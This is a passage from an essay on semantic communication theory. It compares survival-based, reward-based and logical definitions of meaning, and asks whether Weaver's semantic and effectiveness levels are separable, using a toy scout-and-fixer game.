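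Other accounts explain meaning in terms of survival. *Teleosemantics*, an essay by the philosopher David Papineau, discusses vervet monkeys, which run into trees when they hear the alarm call for a leopard. On the account it describes, the call is true when running into trees would help the monkeys survive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert gave a mathematical version in 2018. They scramble the connection between a system and its environment and calculate how much this reduces the system's ability to keep existing. They call the information that affects this ability semantic information.

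Their procedure resembles sending a receiver a message from another case, but it measures survival instead of accuracy. It gives a clear answer for an organism that will starve if it misreads its surroundings. A fixer survives a failed repair, so an evaluator would have to measure the fixer's reward instead, and the account would then be about goals.

The three definitions also treat the earlier cases differently. The coin toss that helps two fixers choose a door has value for their goal but no meaning as a report about the world. The second copy of a symbol has no value for the goal when the first is present, but it would lead a listener who lacked the first to the right belief. An evaluator who says that a message "means" something should state which definition applies.

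### Whether Levels B and C are separate

Gündüz and colleagues argue that Levels A and B are special cases of Level C. They recast Shannon's problem as a guessing game. The sender sees one of M messages and sends a codeword through a noisy channel, and the receiver acts by naming a message. Both earn a reward of 1 if the receiver names the right message and 0 otherwise, so their average reward is the probability of correct delivery. When a close match is enough, the reward can depend on how much the receiver's version differs from the original.

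The construction works, but it doesn't let an evaluator infer success at Level B from success at Level C. With a perfect channel and the tool code, the fixer earns 1 if its job is to repair the machine and 0.5 if its job is to name the fault. Both tasks are games with rewards, but they are different games, so the evaluator still has to choose the one that matches the question.

Gündüz and colleagues also point out that the same message can have different meanings for a receiver in different states. If a message's meaning is the action it leads to, this is true of any message that a receiver combines with what it already knows. The two fixers in Zollman's game respond to "a" with different tools, but both learn the same thing about the machine from it.

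Some engineers assign the levels by who receives the message. *What is Semantic Communication?* (Lan, Wen and colleagues, 2021) associates Level B mainly with human receivers and Level C with machines, which receive messages as instructions or queries. This works for a machine with one fixed response to each command. It works less well for language models, which can use the same report for different purposes and can misunderstand it. In the example with the novice and the clerk, whether a report or an instruction is better depends on what the receiver knows and has to do, and all three receivers could be machines.

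Unlike Gündüz and colleagues, *Semantic Channel Theory* defines success at Level B without a reward. It represents what an agent knows as a set of logical facts and rules, and counts a message as faithful if the receiver can derive the same conclusions as the sender. Suppose the scout knows that the machine has fault 2, that fault 2 needs the wrench, and that the machine therefore needs the wrench. The last statement follows from the first two, so the fixer can still derive it if it is lost. If the first two were lost, the fixer would know which tool to use but not why.

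Only the core facts, those that can't be derived from others, have to reach the receiver. If a sender has 1,024 facts and 32 of them are core, then by the theory's formula the minimum code length depends on log₂ 32 = 5 bits instead of log₂ 1,024 = 10. According to the theory, fidelity is also limited, even over a perfect channel, if the receiver's vocabulary lacks something the message needs. An evaluator can define this Level B failure without mentioning what anyone does.

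The definition requires agents to have explicit facts and a common set of rules for drawing conclusions, and the paper checks its results on a small logical database. Learned symbols and hidden states don't come translated into explicit facts, so an evaluator would first have to translate them and justify the translation by the tests described above. A receiver may also fail to derive a conclusion that follows from its information, as Chu and Shen's model did when it misread a complete table. The theory measures how many steps a conclusion takes, which could help predict such failures.

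Weaver wrote that the semantic and effectiveness problems overlap "in a rather vague way". He doubted the division because he thought Shannon's theory was general enough to be, to a significant degree, a theory of Levels B and C as well. Beck, Bockelmann and Dekorsy (2022) agree in *Semantic Information Recovery in Wireless Networks* that the separation is "rather arbitrary". They treat meaning as a hidden variable that the message should preserve, and they let the user choose the variable. For example, a biologist looking at a picture of a tree wants to know its species, while a child wants to know whether it is good for climbing.

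On this view, goals are further variables. One variable might be what a sensor reading indicates, and the next might concern a wider aim, such as keeping a power plant at a constant temperature. For the scout, the first would be the fault and the second the right tool. Mutual information measures how well a code preserves either one, so Beck and colleagues have a good case that the levels don't need separate mathematics on the sender's side.

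The receiver is harder to fit into this scheme. When the two tools swap functions and only the fixer knows, the scout's symbols carry exactly as much information about the fault and the right tool as before, but the reward is 0 with one fixer and 1 with another. An evaluator can't predict the reward from any measure of the message alone, so even one who accepts Weaver's doubts has to test the receiver separately.
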